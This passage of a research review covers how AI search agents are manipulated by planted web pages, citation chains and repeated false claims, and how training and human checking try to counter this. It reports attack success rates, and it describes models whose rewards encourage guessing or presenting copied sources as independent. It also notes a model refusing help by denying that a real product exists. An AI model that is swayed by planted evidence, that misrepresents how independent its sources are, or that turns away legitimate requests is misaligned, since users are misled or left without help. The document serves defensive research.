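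Somebody also has to choose and update the collection. A new rumour won't be in it for days, and the ticket seller will probably never be added. Levy's worry about trust also applies, since a user who considers PolitiFact biased has little reason to accept an answer that relies on it. Curation works best for a narrow subject where most users accept the same authorities, such as drug doses or tax rules. For other subjects, a system needs a way to judge sources it hasn't seen before.

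### When someone plants the results

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone rigs the search results for a particular question, which nobody had done in the studies described so far. The researchers wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which password manager to use. For each question, they invented a product or service and wrote pages promoting it. They then used software to insert these pages at the top of a list of ten real search results, without publishing anything on the web.

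Each of 13 models answered the 44 questions seven times, once with clean results and once with each of six kinds of manipulation, for 308 cases per model. A manipulation succeeded if the model recommended the invented product. Success rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, and the rate for GPT-5.4-mini was 0.8%. These rates assume that the pages have already reached the top of the results, so the risk in ordinary use is lower. No manipulation of Claude succeeded in 264 attempts, but if the attempts were independent, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1%.

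| Planted material | Average of 13 models | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text or a misleading snippet | 0.3–2.4% | 0–2% | 2–18% |
| One page that looks authoritative | 14% | 11% | 27% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 25% | 9% | 73% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37% | 32% | 66% |

Hidden text rarely worked, perhaps because developers have trained models to resist it. Pages that looked like good evidence worked much better, which supports Schlichtkrull's argument that false statements are harder to filter than hidden instructions. The last row is especially worrying because, on average, the models fell for chains of citations more than twice as often as for a single authoritative page. In these chains, a review cites an official-looking page and a forum post cites both, so a careful reader could see from the citations that all three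 lead back to the same origin.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding copies of the same page had almost no effect. When the pages seemed to come from different sources, the success rate rose from 39% for one page to 55% for two and 77% for three. *Whose Facts Win?* found the opposite pattern, but with smaller models that had to answer immediately. Chen and colleagues tested only one model this way, so it is too early to say that newer models ignore copies. Even if they do, someone who can publish one fake page can usually publish three under different names.

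Failed manipulation attempts could still affect the answer. When models saw pages that cited one another but didn't recommend the product, 15% of their answers had still moved noticeably towards the planted claim. Models were also poor at judging their manipulated answers afterwards. On technology questions, they gave these answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate AI judge that didn't know about the manipulation gave them 0.30.

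### Checking or distrust?

A model could resist a planted page by looking for outside evidence about it, as a fact-checker would. It could also reject anything unfamiliar, or recall which products are well known. Any of these would give the planted page a low success rate in this test.

Running more searches was not enough to prevent manipulation. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran an average of 4.9 searches per case, more than any other model, but the manipulation succeeded in 9.1% of its cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.3 searches and GPT-5.4-mini only 1.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models relied on knowledge from their training. They report that Claude explicitly flagged planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. This is partly lateral reading, since Claude compared the suspicious pages with other sources, but it could do so without leaving the list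 of results.

The search counts can't settle the question, because they don't show what the models searched for. A second search for "best password manager" is very different from a search for the company behind an unknown one. The test's design also made checking harder. To keep conditions the same for every model, the software answered most follow-up queries from a store of prepared results, which could contain the planted pages again. Only sufficiently different queries went to the live web. Claude made about 36 of these in 308 cases, so it rejected most of the planted products without searching the live web. But some of its other queries may have been attempts to look up a product, which the software answered with prepared results.

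As in Schlichtkrull's test of misleading documents, everything planted was fake, so a model that recommends only famous brands would get the same perfect score as one that reads laterally. Adding honest but little-known products with good independent reviews would distinguish the two, since only the lateral reader would accept them.

In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues asked AI models for add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant that users can extend. With ordinary search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it said that OpenClaw, or a way to add skills to it, did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers in all ten. When the results included three pages promoting an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and gave the command to install it, while Claude never did.

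This suggests that neither model was reliably checking. GPT-5.4-mini had resisted nearly all the fake password managers and financial products, which it could judge from what it already knew, but it accepted fake skills for products it probably knew much less about. Claude wasn't fooled by the fakes, but it also turned away users asking about something real. It didn't deny that products existed in 11 clean cases involving another AI assistant and ordinary developer tools, and it stopped denying OpenClaw's existence when the task was only to read information and not to act on it. Being more careful when the stakes are higher is reasonable, but searching for OpenClaw's makers would have been more useful than denying it existed.

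Telling models to check sources helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues told three of the more vulnerable models to examine sources, treat web content as potentially hostile, and find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. However, three planted pages under different names can appear to satisfy the instruction to find independent sources.

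## Training search agents to look for independent evidence, 2026

Telling models to check sources gave them only partial protection against planted pages, so researchers have also tried to train better habits into them. OpenAI had trained WebGPT on people's choices between answers, which took a lot of human work and encouraged the model to cite whatever people would find convincing. Since 2025, many search agents have instead learned from whether their final answer is right, which takes much less work to judge.

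### Rewarding only the right answer

*Search-R1* (2025) set a pattern that several other projects followed. The model gets a question with a known short answer and searches a copy of Wikipedia. Each query returns three passages, and the model can make up to four queries before it answers. A program awards 1 point if the answer matches the stored one and 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning then makes the searches and reasoning that led to matching answers more likely. *ReSearch* (2025) gives partial credit for overlapping words and scores the format of the answer. *R1-Searcher* (2025) first trains the model to use the search tool, then to answer questions with it.

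With this reward, a program can score each answer with almost no computation, and a model can't earn the point by citing a reference that merely looks good. Search-R1 improved two models by an average of 41% and 20% over systems that retrieve passages and answer from them. But according to the paper, it was unclear whether rewarding outcomes would teach "meaningful and consistent search behaviors".

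One reason for doubt is that the reward gives a model little incentive to keep searching. Suppose a model reads in its first passage that somebody entered publishing in 1887. Passages in an unaltered copy of Wikipedia are usually right, so a second search would rarely change the answer, and it could never raise the reward above 1. The model's instructions don't require a second search either. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for example, prompts the model to search if it lacks some knowledge and to answer once it needs no more. A model that has read a confident false statement can therefore stop searching, because it already has an answer.

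The reward is also the same whether an answer's evidence is good or bad. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four answers to the same question. All four give the correct year, 1945, and each earns 1 point. One cites two independent sources, one cites three pages with the same origin, one ignores a page that contradicts the answer, and one cites that page as support.

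Finally, the reward discourages abstention, since a wrong guess costs the model nothing.

### Eight false echoes

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured what happens to such agents when somebody repeats a false claim. They used 1,114 questions that take at least two steps to answer. One asks when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. Wikipedia's article on Flannery names William Randolph Hearst, and its article on Hearst gives the year, 1887.

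For each question, a language model wrote a short passage that stated a plausible wrong answer, such as 1890, without support, then paraphrased the passage up to eight times. Yang and colleagues added these echoes to the 21 million Wikipedia passages and kept the primary passage, which correctly answers the question. Their main measure was deference, the share of previously correct answers that changed to the false one.

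One echo overturned 29% to 48% of correct answers in the main comparison of four agents. Eight echoes overturned 58% to 73% across five untrained models and seven published search agents. A model with 32 billion parameters deferred about as often as one with 7 billion.

These percentages cover fewer questions than they seem to. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered only about 200 of the 1,114 questions correctly before anyone added echoes. The questions are hard for models of this size, and stronger models might be harder to mislead.

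Yang and colleagues also tested echoes of the true answer, using the same text with only the answer swapped so that the style could not reveal which claims were false. Eight true echoes raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, while eight false ones lowered it to 5–9%. In both cases, Search-R1 cut its average number of searches from about 2.5 to 1.9, because it stopped when it found an answer, whether or not that answer was true.

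### Why the echoes worked

Each search returns only three passages, so eight echoes can easily fill the list. The table covers questions that three agents, all based on Qwen2.5-7B, had answered correctly without echoes. It shows how much the results with echoes depended on whether an agent still found the primary passage.

| | One echo | Eight echoes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that retrieved the primary passage | 53–72% | 20–31% |
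| Deference in runs that retrieved it | 27–39% | 25–34% |
| Deference in runs that missed it | 52–66% | 70–85% |

Agents that had the primary passage resisted eight echoes about as well as one. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents weigh evidence well but struggle to find it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, by contrast, repetition swayed models even when they were shown both sides.

The conclusion is probably too strong, because the runs that found the primary passage may have involved easier questions. A further experiment supports this doubt. The researchers forced Search-R1 to make at least three searches and stopped the search tool from returning the same passages again. Search-R1 then found the primary passage for 29.5% of all questions, up from 13.3%, but it still deferred in 55.5% of cases. Yang and colleagues explain that such agents sometimes side with the echoes even after retrieving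 the primary passage.

The forced searches were also often poor. One question was who wrote a song performed by Brandi Carlile. The correct answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the echoes name Tim Hanseroth, his twin brother and bandmate. In an ordinary run, Search-R1 used its second query to look up Tim Hanseroth, found that he did write songs for Carlile, and answered with his name. People who pasted a false headline into Google made a similar mistake.

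Training a model on right answers doesn't appear to protect it against echoes, but the evidence is mixed on whether it makes deference worse, as Yang and colleagues say it does. Search-R1 deferred more than the model it started from, but results varied among the models that Yang and colleagues trained themselves. For Qwen2.5-7B, deference to eight echoes rose from 59% to 68%, while deference to one echo fell from 42% to 35%. For Llama-3.1-8B, deference to eight echoes fell slightly, from 70% to 67%.

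The effect on abstention is much clearer. In another test, Yang and colleagues deleted the primary passage and any related passage that gave the answer, so the agent should have abstained. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of training on right answers, it abstained on 3% to 14%, depending on the run.

All the models abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there, so even the original 47% doesn't mean that the model could tell the difference. Qwen2.5-7B abstained often whether or not the evidence was there, much like a student who distrusts every website, and training removed this caution without making the model better at recognising missing evidence.

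### How EchoSpec trains an agent

EchoSpec, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, changes both the material the agent searches and the reward. During training, the agent meets the same question in an unaltered corpus and in altered ones:

| Change to the corpus | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the primary passage | Give the original answer |
| Add echoes of a false claim | Give the original answer |
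| Add echoes of the true claim | Give the original answer |
| Edit the primary passage so that it states another answer | Give the new answer |
| Delete the primary passage | Abstain |

No simple rule works in every row. An agent fails the second row if it believes whatever it reads most often, the third if it rejects every repeated claim, and the fourth if it relies on memory. An agent that always abstains passes only the last row. This design avoids the weakness of the earlier tests in which every planted document was false.

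Training begins with a warm-start, in which the model imitates good examples. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows now and then, and untrained models rarely searched past the echoes. To produce examples, Yang and colleagues gave a larger model a hint that named the chain of articles leading to the answer. They kept a run only if it met three conditions:

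- It retrieved the primary passage and answered correctly, or abstained after at least three searches if the passage was gone.
- It searched for an article named in the hint only after that article's title had appeared in the question or in an earlier passage.
- Its reasoning didn't mention the hint.

The second condition matters because the smaller model would have no hint, so it had to learn from examples in which a searcher gets from Flannery to Hearst using only what is on the page. The researchers then removed the hints from the 3,582 remaining runs and trained the smaller model on them.

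### When is it worth answering?

The second stage is reinforcement learning with this reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, primary passage retrieved | 1 |
| Right answer, primary passage not retrieved | 0.25 |
| Abstention when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Abstention when the question has an answer | 0 |
| Anything else, such as a wrong answer | −λ |

The penalty λ determines how sure the agent should be before it answers. Suppose the agent has retrieved the primary passage and its answer has a probability *p* of being right. Answering then earns, on average,

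*p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ*

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better only if this is positive, which means that

*p > λ / (1 + λ)*

If λ is 1, the threshold is 1/2. An agent that is 60% sure earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average by answering, while one that is 40% sure would lose 0.2 on average, so it should abstain. If λ is 0, as when training rewards right answers without penalizing wrong ones, the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making. A developer who wants answers only when the agent is at least 90% sure would set λ to 9.

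Yang and colleagues used a λ of 0.1, which puts the threshold for answering at only 9%. The threshold is higher when the agent hasn't found the primary passage, because a right answer then earns only 0.25. The agent then needs to be more than 0.1/0.35, or 29%, sure. The passage may also be gone, in which case abstaining would earn a full point. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance of this, abstaining is worth 0.1 on average, and the threshold rises to 0.2/0.35, or 57%.

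The threshold describes the best strategy for an agent that knows its own chances. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't guarantee that an agent's confidence will be accurate.

A standard step in this kind of training would also have made the size of the penalty, λ, irrelevant. The agent tries each question several times, and the software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an agent abstains twice and gives four wrong answers. With a λ of 0.1, the reward is 0 for abstaining and −0.1 for a wrong answer, and the resulting scores are +1.41 and −0.71. With a λ of 1, the scores are the same, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. Yang and colleagues therefore left out the division. When they kept it, the agent soon abstained on 61% to 79% of the questions it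 could have answered.

The agent also gets a bonus for retrieving the primary passage and the articles that lead to it. It gets this bonus whether it answers or abstains, so the bonus encourages searching without changing the threshold for answering.

### What the training achieved

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. TrustRAG is a filter that groups similar passages and removes suspicious clusters before the model reads them. The third and fourth columns cover all questions, including those the agents could not answer without echoes.

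| Agent | Deferred to one echo | Deferred to eight | Found primary passage despite eight | Right despite eight | Abstained when evidence was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42% | 59% | 7% | 6% | 49% |
| Untrained, with TrustRAG | 35% | 23% | 11% | 9% | 48% |
| Search-R1 | 46% | 69% | 13% | 7% | 0% |
| Trained on right answers | 35% | 68% | 16% | 8% | 1% |
| EchoSpec | 14% | 29% | 26% | 17% | 38% |
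| EchoSpec, with TrustRAG | 14% | 13% | 29% | 19% | 37% |

On the Flannery question, Search-R1 made one search, retrieved three echoes and answered 1890. The EchoSpec agent's first search returned both echoes and the article on Flannery. The agent then searched for Hearst's biography, then for his entry into publishing, and found the year 1887 in the article on Hearst. TrustRAG removed the echoes for the untrained model but could not supply the missing article, so the model abstained.

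The improvement also held for two other models and for search tools that the agent had not used in training. But deference to eight echoes still averaged 29% to 31% across the two test sets. It was 19% on the set whose echoes were written by the same language model as the training echoes, and 39% on the set whose echoes came from a different model. The second figure is the better guide to what would happen on the web, where a developer can't choose who writes the false claims.

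Most of that gap comes from cases where the agent never found the primary passage. In those cases, it deferred 32% of the time on the familiar echoes and 57% on the unfamiliar ones. When it found the passage, the rates were only 6% and 13%. So the agent seems to have learned both to look further and, to some extent, to recognise the style of the training echoes.

The EchoSpec agent also became only a little better at abstaining when it should. It abstained on 38% of questions whose evidence had been deleted and 28% of those with the evidence intact. The version based on Llama-3.1-8B did better, abstaining on 53% and 25%, respectively.

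Yang and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the warm-start, the agent deferred to eight echoes 69% of the time, so the reward alone did not reduce this deference. With the warm-start alone, the figure was 47%. Setting λ to zero hardly changed deference but cut abstention from 38% to 21%. Neither giving the full point for right answers without the primary passage nor removing the search bonus clearly changed deference. The agent seems to have learned to look for primary evidence mainly by copying examples of such searches, with reinforcement learning strengthening the habit afterwards.

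This caution reduces the number of ordinary questions EchoSpec gets right. Across seven standard question sets without planted echoes, it declined about a quarter of the questions and answered 35% of the total correctly, compared with 38% for Search-R1. When EchoSpec did answer, it was right 47% of the time, still against 38% for Search-R1 overall. Search-R1 was wrong on 78% of the questions that EchoSpec declined, so most of the abstentions were sensible. Whether it is worth giving up some correct answers to avoid wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

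### Checking where the citations come from

EchoSpec needs questions for which researchers already know the primary passage. Most questions people ask a search assistant have no single primary passage, and a good answer has to combine several pages. Zhao and colleagues at Peking University, Tencent and Renmin University studied such questions using answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao.

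An audit covered 256 answers that an automatic checker had already passed as correct. In 85 of them (33.2%), the answer cited several pages for its main claim, but all of them had taken it from the same source. Another 32 answers ignored a conflict between the retrieved pages, and 23 had no valid citation. A user who counted the links would have been misled about the strength of the evidence in a third of cases, even though the answers were right. The data are mostly in Chinese and come from one service, so the share may be different elsewhere.

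The audit used a six-layer test. A language model judges an answer one layer at a time and stops at the first failure. The answer's score is the number of the layer it failed, or 7 if it had no failures.

1. Does the main claim cite a page that exists and is about the right subject?
2. Do at least two cited pages support it?
3. Do those pages draw on at least two independent origins?
4. If the retrieved pages conflict, does the answer acknowledge this?
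5. If the pages agree, does the answer avoid claiming more or less than they do? If they conflict, does it name which source takes which position?
6. If they conflict, does the answer weigh the sources sensibly by authority, date and consistency?

The third layer comes closest to the idea of independence in the first section. The judge has to trace each page's support for the claim to its origin. Reposts of a news agency report share one origin, as do paraphrases of a press release or two analyses of the same dataset. Two reporters who each interviewed witnesses count as separate origins, even if they covered the same event. An answer that relied on forty travel blogs for the 90% refund would therefore score 3.

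However, the judge works only from the retrieved pages and each one's address, date and authority label, and doesn't look anything up. It can detect identical quotations or phrases like "according to AP", but a blogger who rewrites a press release without naming it will look like an independent source. The planted pages in the previous section, which seemed to come from separate publishers, would probably pass for the same reason.

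The order of the layers is also debatable. For a company's founding date, an answer that cites three blogs copying each other scores 3, while one that cites only the official company register scores 2, even though a fact-checker would prefer the register.

Although the sixth layer emphasizes authority, it sensibly allows an answer to pass either by choosing a source and giving a good reason, or by saying that the evidence is too weak to settle the matter and explaining what is missing.

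### Turning the test into a reward

A large model could apply the six-layer test, but training requires hundreds of thousands of judgements, so Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to do it. Real answers gave them too few examples of failure at the later layers, with only two of the 256 failing at the sixth. They therefore took real questions and the pages retrieved for them, rewrote each answer so that it would either fail at a chosen layer or pass every layer, and added pages where they needed a conflict or an independent source.

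At first, a simple rule based on date format, length and the absence of stray web-page text caught 90.5% of the added pages with no false alarms. A model trained on this material could have learned to look for tidy pages instead of judging evidence, so the researchers disguised the additions to match the pages around them. Frontier models and human experts then checked the benchmark examples, leaving 1,160.

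The small model, with 4 billion parameters, learned first by imitating a larger model's judgements and then through reinforcement learning. Its share of correct scores on the benchmark rose from 38% to 84%. Only one of the untrained models did better, at 87%, and it wrote more than six times as much text per judgement. Longer reasoning didn't always help, and it lowered the result for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 53% to 42%.

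Zhao and colleagues then used the small judge to train another model, Qwen3-8B, to write better answers. This model could not search. It received a question and a fixed set of pages and wrote an answer, which earned

*(score − 1) / 6*

so that a score of 1 was worth nothing and a score of 7 was worth a full point. Being right earned nothing extra. After 200 training steps, an independent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers to 512 questions. The average had risen from 2.83 to 4.19.

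| Score | What it means | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | One source | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | Several pages, one origin | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | Conflict ignored | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | Evidence combined or attributed badly | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | Conflict resolved badly | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | Passed every layer | 25 | 50 |

The biggest change is at the top of the table, where 166 answers stopped failing for lack of a citation. Citation format accounts for much of the improvement, though Zhao and colleagues are right that it does not account for all of it. Before training, answers with a valid citation already averaged 3.88. If the model had only learned to cite, and the newly cited answers had been as good as those, the overall average would have risen to about 3.77. That rise would be roughly two thirds of the actual gain.

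Choosing independent sources, the skill that matters most for lateral reading, improved less. Of the answers that cited at least two supporting pages, 43% failed the independence test before training and 35% failed it afterwards. The total number of failures rose because many more answers cited at least two supporting pages after training.

The scores may also be inflated. If all the retrieved pages trace back to one press release, no honest answer can score above 3, because there is no independent source to cite. A higher score means that either the judge made a mistake or the model learned to present copies as corroboration. Zhao and colleagues describe a check in which they separate out such questions and look for scores above 3. They report no result for it, so it is unclear how much of the gain is inflation.

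The reward could encourage models to overstate how independent their sources are. A model that writes "all of these reports repeat the company's statement" has told the user what a lateral reader would want to know, but still scores 3. It could score higher by making the reports sound independent, if the judge failed to notice. A small change, such as giving extra credit to answers that state that their sources share one origin, might help. Letting the model search again would help more, because it could then look for a second origin.

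### Other rewards for evidence

Several other projects from 2026 reward an agent for its use of evidence, but their definitions of a source differ. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses two sources, the model's own memory and the text it has retrieved. For every query, the model answers once from memory, without access to its earlier reasoning, while the search tool fetches passages. The model then receives both and declares which it is using. The reward has three parts, for a correct answer, the correct format, and an answer that matches the declared source.

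In 16.1% of Search-R1's runs, the reasoning or answer didn't rest on the information the model had been given, according to an AI judge. SOAR reduced the figure to 4.1%. It also held up better than Search-R1 when researchers replaced the retrieved evidence with misleading text in 5% of the training examples. But an agent that faithfully repeats the ticket seller's promise has used its source correctly by this standard. SOAR can make it easier to see that the promise came from the web, but the user would still have to find out whether to believe it.

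*STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that aims to reward the searches that produced useful evidence. The researchers found that 83.5% of the steps in an agent's successful runs turned up none of the evidence needed for the answer, yet ordinary training rewards every step in a successful run equally. STAMP traces each supporting page that the answer cites back to the search that first found it and gives that search more of the credit. On three tests of difficult web searches, accuracy was 2 to 5.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

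The method could make agents less likely to run background checks, though. If an agent looks up a website's owner, finds nothing wrong and returns to its original page, the search has added no supporting page to the answer. STAMP doesn't penalize that search, but it gives the extra credit to other searches.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToE*, describe a fact-checking system that comes closer to what a human fact-checker does. ToE stands for Tree of Evidence. The system starts with a claim and searches for evidence, and if the evidence is too weak, it splits the claim into two to four smaller ones and investigates those. At each step, a small network chooses among eight actions:

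- search the general web
- search for counter-evidence
- search academic papers
- search Wikipedia
- search social media
- search fact-checking sites
- search Reddit
- stop

The network earns a reward when a search makes the verdict more reliable or changes the estimated probability that the claim is true. It gets a bonus of 0.1 for finding an authoritative source and loses 0.01 for every search. Suppose a search raises the reliability score from 0.4 to 0.6, moves the probability by 0.1 and finds an official document. The network then earns 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.34, plus a small amount for each new piece of evidence.

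Looking for counter-evidence seems useful. Without that action, accuracy in a test fell from 80% to 63%, and the system recognised only half of the false claims instead of three quarters. But the test had just 30 claims, so the drop from three quarters to half amounts to three false claims. Removing Wikipedia and the fact-checking sites lowered accuracy more, to 57%. As with the curated collection in the previous section, some of the system's success may come from finding somebody else's verdict.

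ToE also uses a language model to label each document as a primary report or a republication. An agent needs this label to give repeated reports less weight, but Wang and colleagues list only a document's stance, type of source, relevance and credibility as inputs to the network that scores the evidence. Since the reward also increases with each new piece of evidence, up to four per search, an agent could gain a little reward by collecting copies.

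### Does anything reward finding out who is behind a page?

EchoSpec trains agents well in one part of lateral reading, tracing a claim to its primary source, but it doesn't train them to investigate that source. The passages carry no information about their publisher, and the primary passage is always a Wikipedia article, either genuine or edited. An agent trained this way learns to discount a bare claim until it finds an article that explains the matter properly. If the owner of minimumwage.com had written a long, well-organised article about Danish wages, the agent would have had no reason to look for Berman and Company.

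In the work of Zhao and colleagues, each retrieved page comes already labeled with its level of authority, and the sixth layer tests whether the answer uses such information sensibly. This resembles giving a model a finished media background check, which earlier experiments found helpful. But it doesn't teach the model to produce one, and the model that writes the answers can't run a search to verify a label.

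ToE comes closest to lateral reading. It splits a claim into smaller ones, one of which can concern the source's credibility, and can then search the web for evidence about that. The system earns a reward if the search makes its verdict more reliable. But Wang and colleagues don't report how often it checks sources this way or whether doing so helps. For ordinary documents, a language model judges authority from the text, the web address and the author's name, which is closer to recognising a familiar name than to looking up an unfamiliar one.

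None of these methods specifically rewards an agent for leaving a page to find out who produced it. ToE can reward this only indirectly, and the others reward it only if it leads to a better answer or better citations.

Training on altered corpora could reward agents more directly for seeking independent evidence. For example, an agent could be asked whether the £100 ticket is a good buy in two versions of the web. In one, a consumer organisation reports that buyers never got their refunds, and in the other it reports that they did. The seller's page is the same in both, so an agent that reads only that page will be right half the time at best, and has to search for the seller's name to do better.

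The training would need many such pairs, with invented companies so that the model can't answer from its earlier training, and with some honest sellers whose websites look bad. It should also include a third version in which nobody else has written about the seller, and the right response is to tell the user that no outside evidence exists.

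## The people who check AI answers and how they are trained, 2021 to 2026

Search agents trained to resist repeated false claims still accept some of them, so people have to check what the agents write. In most of the trials, students and adults judged a web page, a post or a news article. But some of the usual steps don't work on a chatbot's answer.

### No author to look up

Angela Laflen, who teaches writing at California State University, Sacramento, asked Google's Gemini for a paper arguing that buildings should have no stairs, and told it to use real sources. The paper was well organised and cited the US Centers for Disease Control, the National Safety Council and the World Health Organization (WHO). Only the WHO report existed as cited, and it doesn't call for eliminating stairs. The only visible warning was that two references looked incomplete. In *Traditional Information Literacy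 Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, a chapter whose title states the belief she argues against, Laflen (2026) concludes that close reading could not have revealed the faulty citations or the misuse of the WHO report.

A lateral reader would normally start by finding out who wrote the paper. Gemini wrote this one, but knowing that doesn't help much, because Gemini writes good and bad papers in the same style. Its general record gives a starting point. If a chatbot is right 88% of the time, a reader can begin with 88% confidence in any one answer, but can't tell from the record which answers are wrong.

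The reader therefore has to check whether each cited source exists and says what the chatbot claims, who is behind it, and whether independent sources agree. Two of the stairs paper's three references do not exist, and the third does not say what the chatbot claims. Laflen expects misread sources to remain a problem even if invented ones become rare.

Laflen's students tried this on definitions that ChatGPT had written for a glossary of electronic waste. They looked up which version of ChatGPT they had used and what data it had learned from, then found three to five other definitions online and compared them. Most of ChatGPT's definitions were accurate. But one student found, by comparing definitions, that its definition of "end of use" better suited "end of life". She had known neither term beforehand. Laflen doesn't report that looking up the version helped anyone. This is a classroom account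 without a comparison group, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

Wineburg has made a similar case with the writer Nadav Ziv. In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, Wineburg and Ziv (2024) warned that schools risked repeating with AI the mistakes they had made when teaching students to use the internet. The two wrote that young people judge online content by how it looks and sounds, and that AI can make information feel persuasive even when it is invented. In October 2026, they told teachers in *Think Your Students Know More About AI Than You Do?* that students have important gaps in their understanding of AI (Wineburg and Ziv, 2026).

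A confident tone is especially poor evidence that an answer is correct. Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, compare chatbots to students who haven't done the reading but raise their hands anyway. They cite OpenAI researchers' finding that "I don't know" gets the same score in training as a wrong answer, a scoring rule that encourages the guessing described in the previous section.

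Ziv and Wineburg (2025) also relay Wikipedia's request that people look for citations and click through to the original sources. They note that language models are trained on Wikipedia. If a reader checks a chatbot's claim against Wikipedia, the chatbot may have learned the claim there, in which case the two count as only one source. The reader can check the claim better by following the Wikipedia article's references.

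### How often users question an answer

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers and the message each user sent next. The conversations came from a collection of publicly shared chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share.

A language model sorted the users' replies. In about three quarters of cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that somebody could check. Biswas and Lin divide these replies into three kinds:

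- Checking, in which the user asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation, for example "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"
- Challenging, in which the user says the answer is wrong or offers a correction.
- Accepting, in which the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies. That is more often than one might expect from the classroom trials, where only 3 of 87 nutrition students left a dubious website before their lessons. But a user who types "Are you sure?" is still relying on the system that made the claim. If a chatbot confirms 95% of its correct answers and 85% of its wrong ones, a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1, the same as the ticket seller's professional layout in the first section. Asking for a source is more useful if the user then opens it.

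The records can't show whether users checked answers elsewhere, because they contain no clicks or outside searches. A user who confirmed a deadline on an official website and then continued the conversation would count as accepting the answer. The study also leaves out answers that received no reply, including the last answer in a conversation, which may be the one the user acts on. One researcher reviewed samples of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of those for checking and 92% of those for challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

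Users often had little to inspect. Software flagged about 32% of the answers as mentioning research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, while only 1.3% contained a web address. In a small check, about two thirds of the flags were correct, so correctly flagged answers make up closer to 21% of all answers, which is still about 16 times the share with a web address.

Some of this gap may exist because the released data didn't preserve links that users saw. About 10% of Perplexity's answers named a source in a citation-like way, and 40% of those had no link or other source information in the data. The figures are therefore better evidence of how answers were worded than of what users saw.

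People were more likely to check or challenge an answer, rather than accept it, when it contained links. After adjusting for differences between platforms, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.73 times as high for answers with web addresses as for other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.86 times as high. Links may help people notice mistakes, or chatbots may supply them on subjects that people already dispute. The study can't separate these explanations.

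The wording of an answer barely predicted what the user would do next. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting rose by only 10%, and that of challenging to accepting by 4%. The task mattered somewhat more. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, Biswas and Lin picked out the tenth with the most questioning, in which users questioned at least 71% of answers. This group included 14% of the conversations about technical help and 5% of those about writing. One likely reason is that a user who runs faulty code soon finds out that it doesn't work, whereas nothing similar alerts a user to a false statement about the safety of stairs.

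### What employers tell paid raters to do

Google employs people to rate search results and uses their ratings to judge whether planned changes would improve its search engine. Google says the aim of the raters' instructions is to return relevant results from the most reliable sources available. The first part of Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) covers web page quality and includes a section on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, such as health and finance.

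These raters have to read laterally. Ahrefs' *Google’s Quality Raters Guidelines Demystified for SEOs*, a guide for people who want their sites to rank higher, quotes Google's warning that "many websites are eager to tell users how great they are". Google therefore instructs raters to look at what others have published about a site or author, such as news articles, Wikipedia entries, forum discussions and ratings from independent organisations. The quotation comes from a 172-page edition, and the wording may have changed since. Google revises the document two or three times a year, according to Grounding Page's *Google Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, and the September 2025 edition has 182 pages.

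The search for a site's reputation should leave out the site's own pages. A Google user can do this by typing a minus sign, the word "site", a colon and the address. For the minimum-wage site in the Stanford study, the query would be:

*minimumwage.com -site:minimumwage.com*

This would have removed the site's own pages from Historian K's results. She might also have needed to exclude the Employment Policies Institute's main site, since a front group can own several web addresses.

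A rater can run such a search on each source that a chatbot's answer cites, but one search isn't enough to investigate the whole answer. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per answer in one of the earlier studies. At a minute each, checking them all would take 20 minutes, so a rater would have to pick out the one or two that the main claim depends on.

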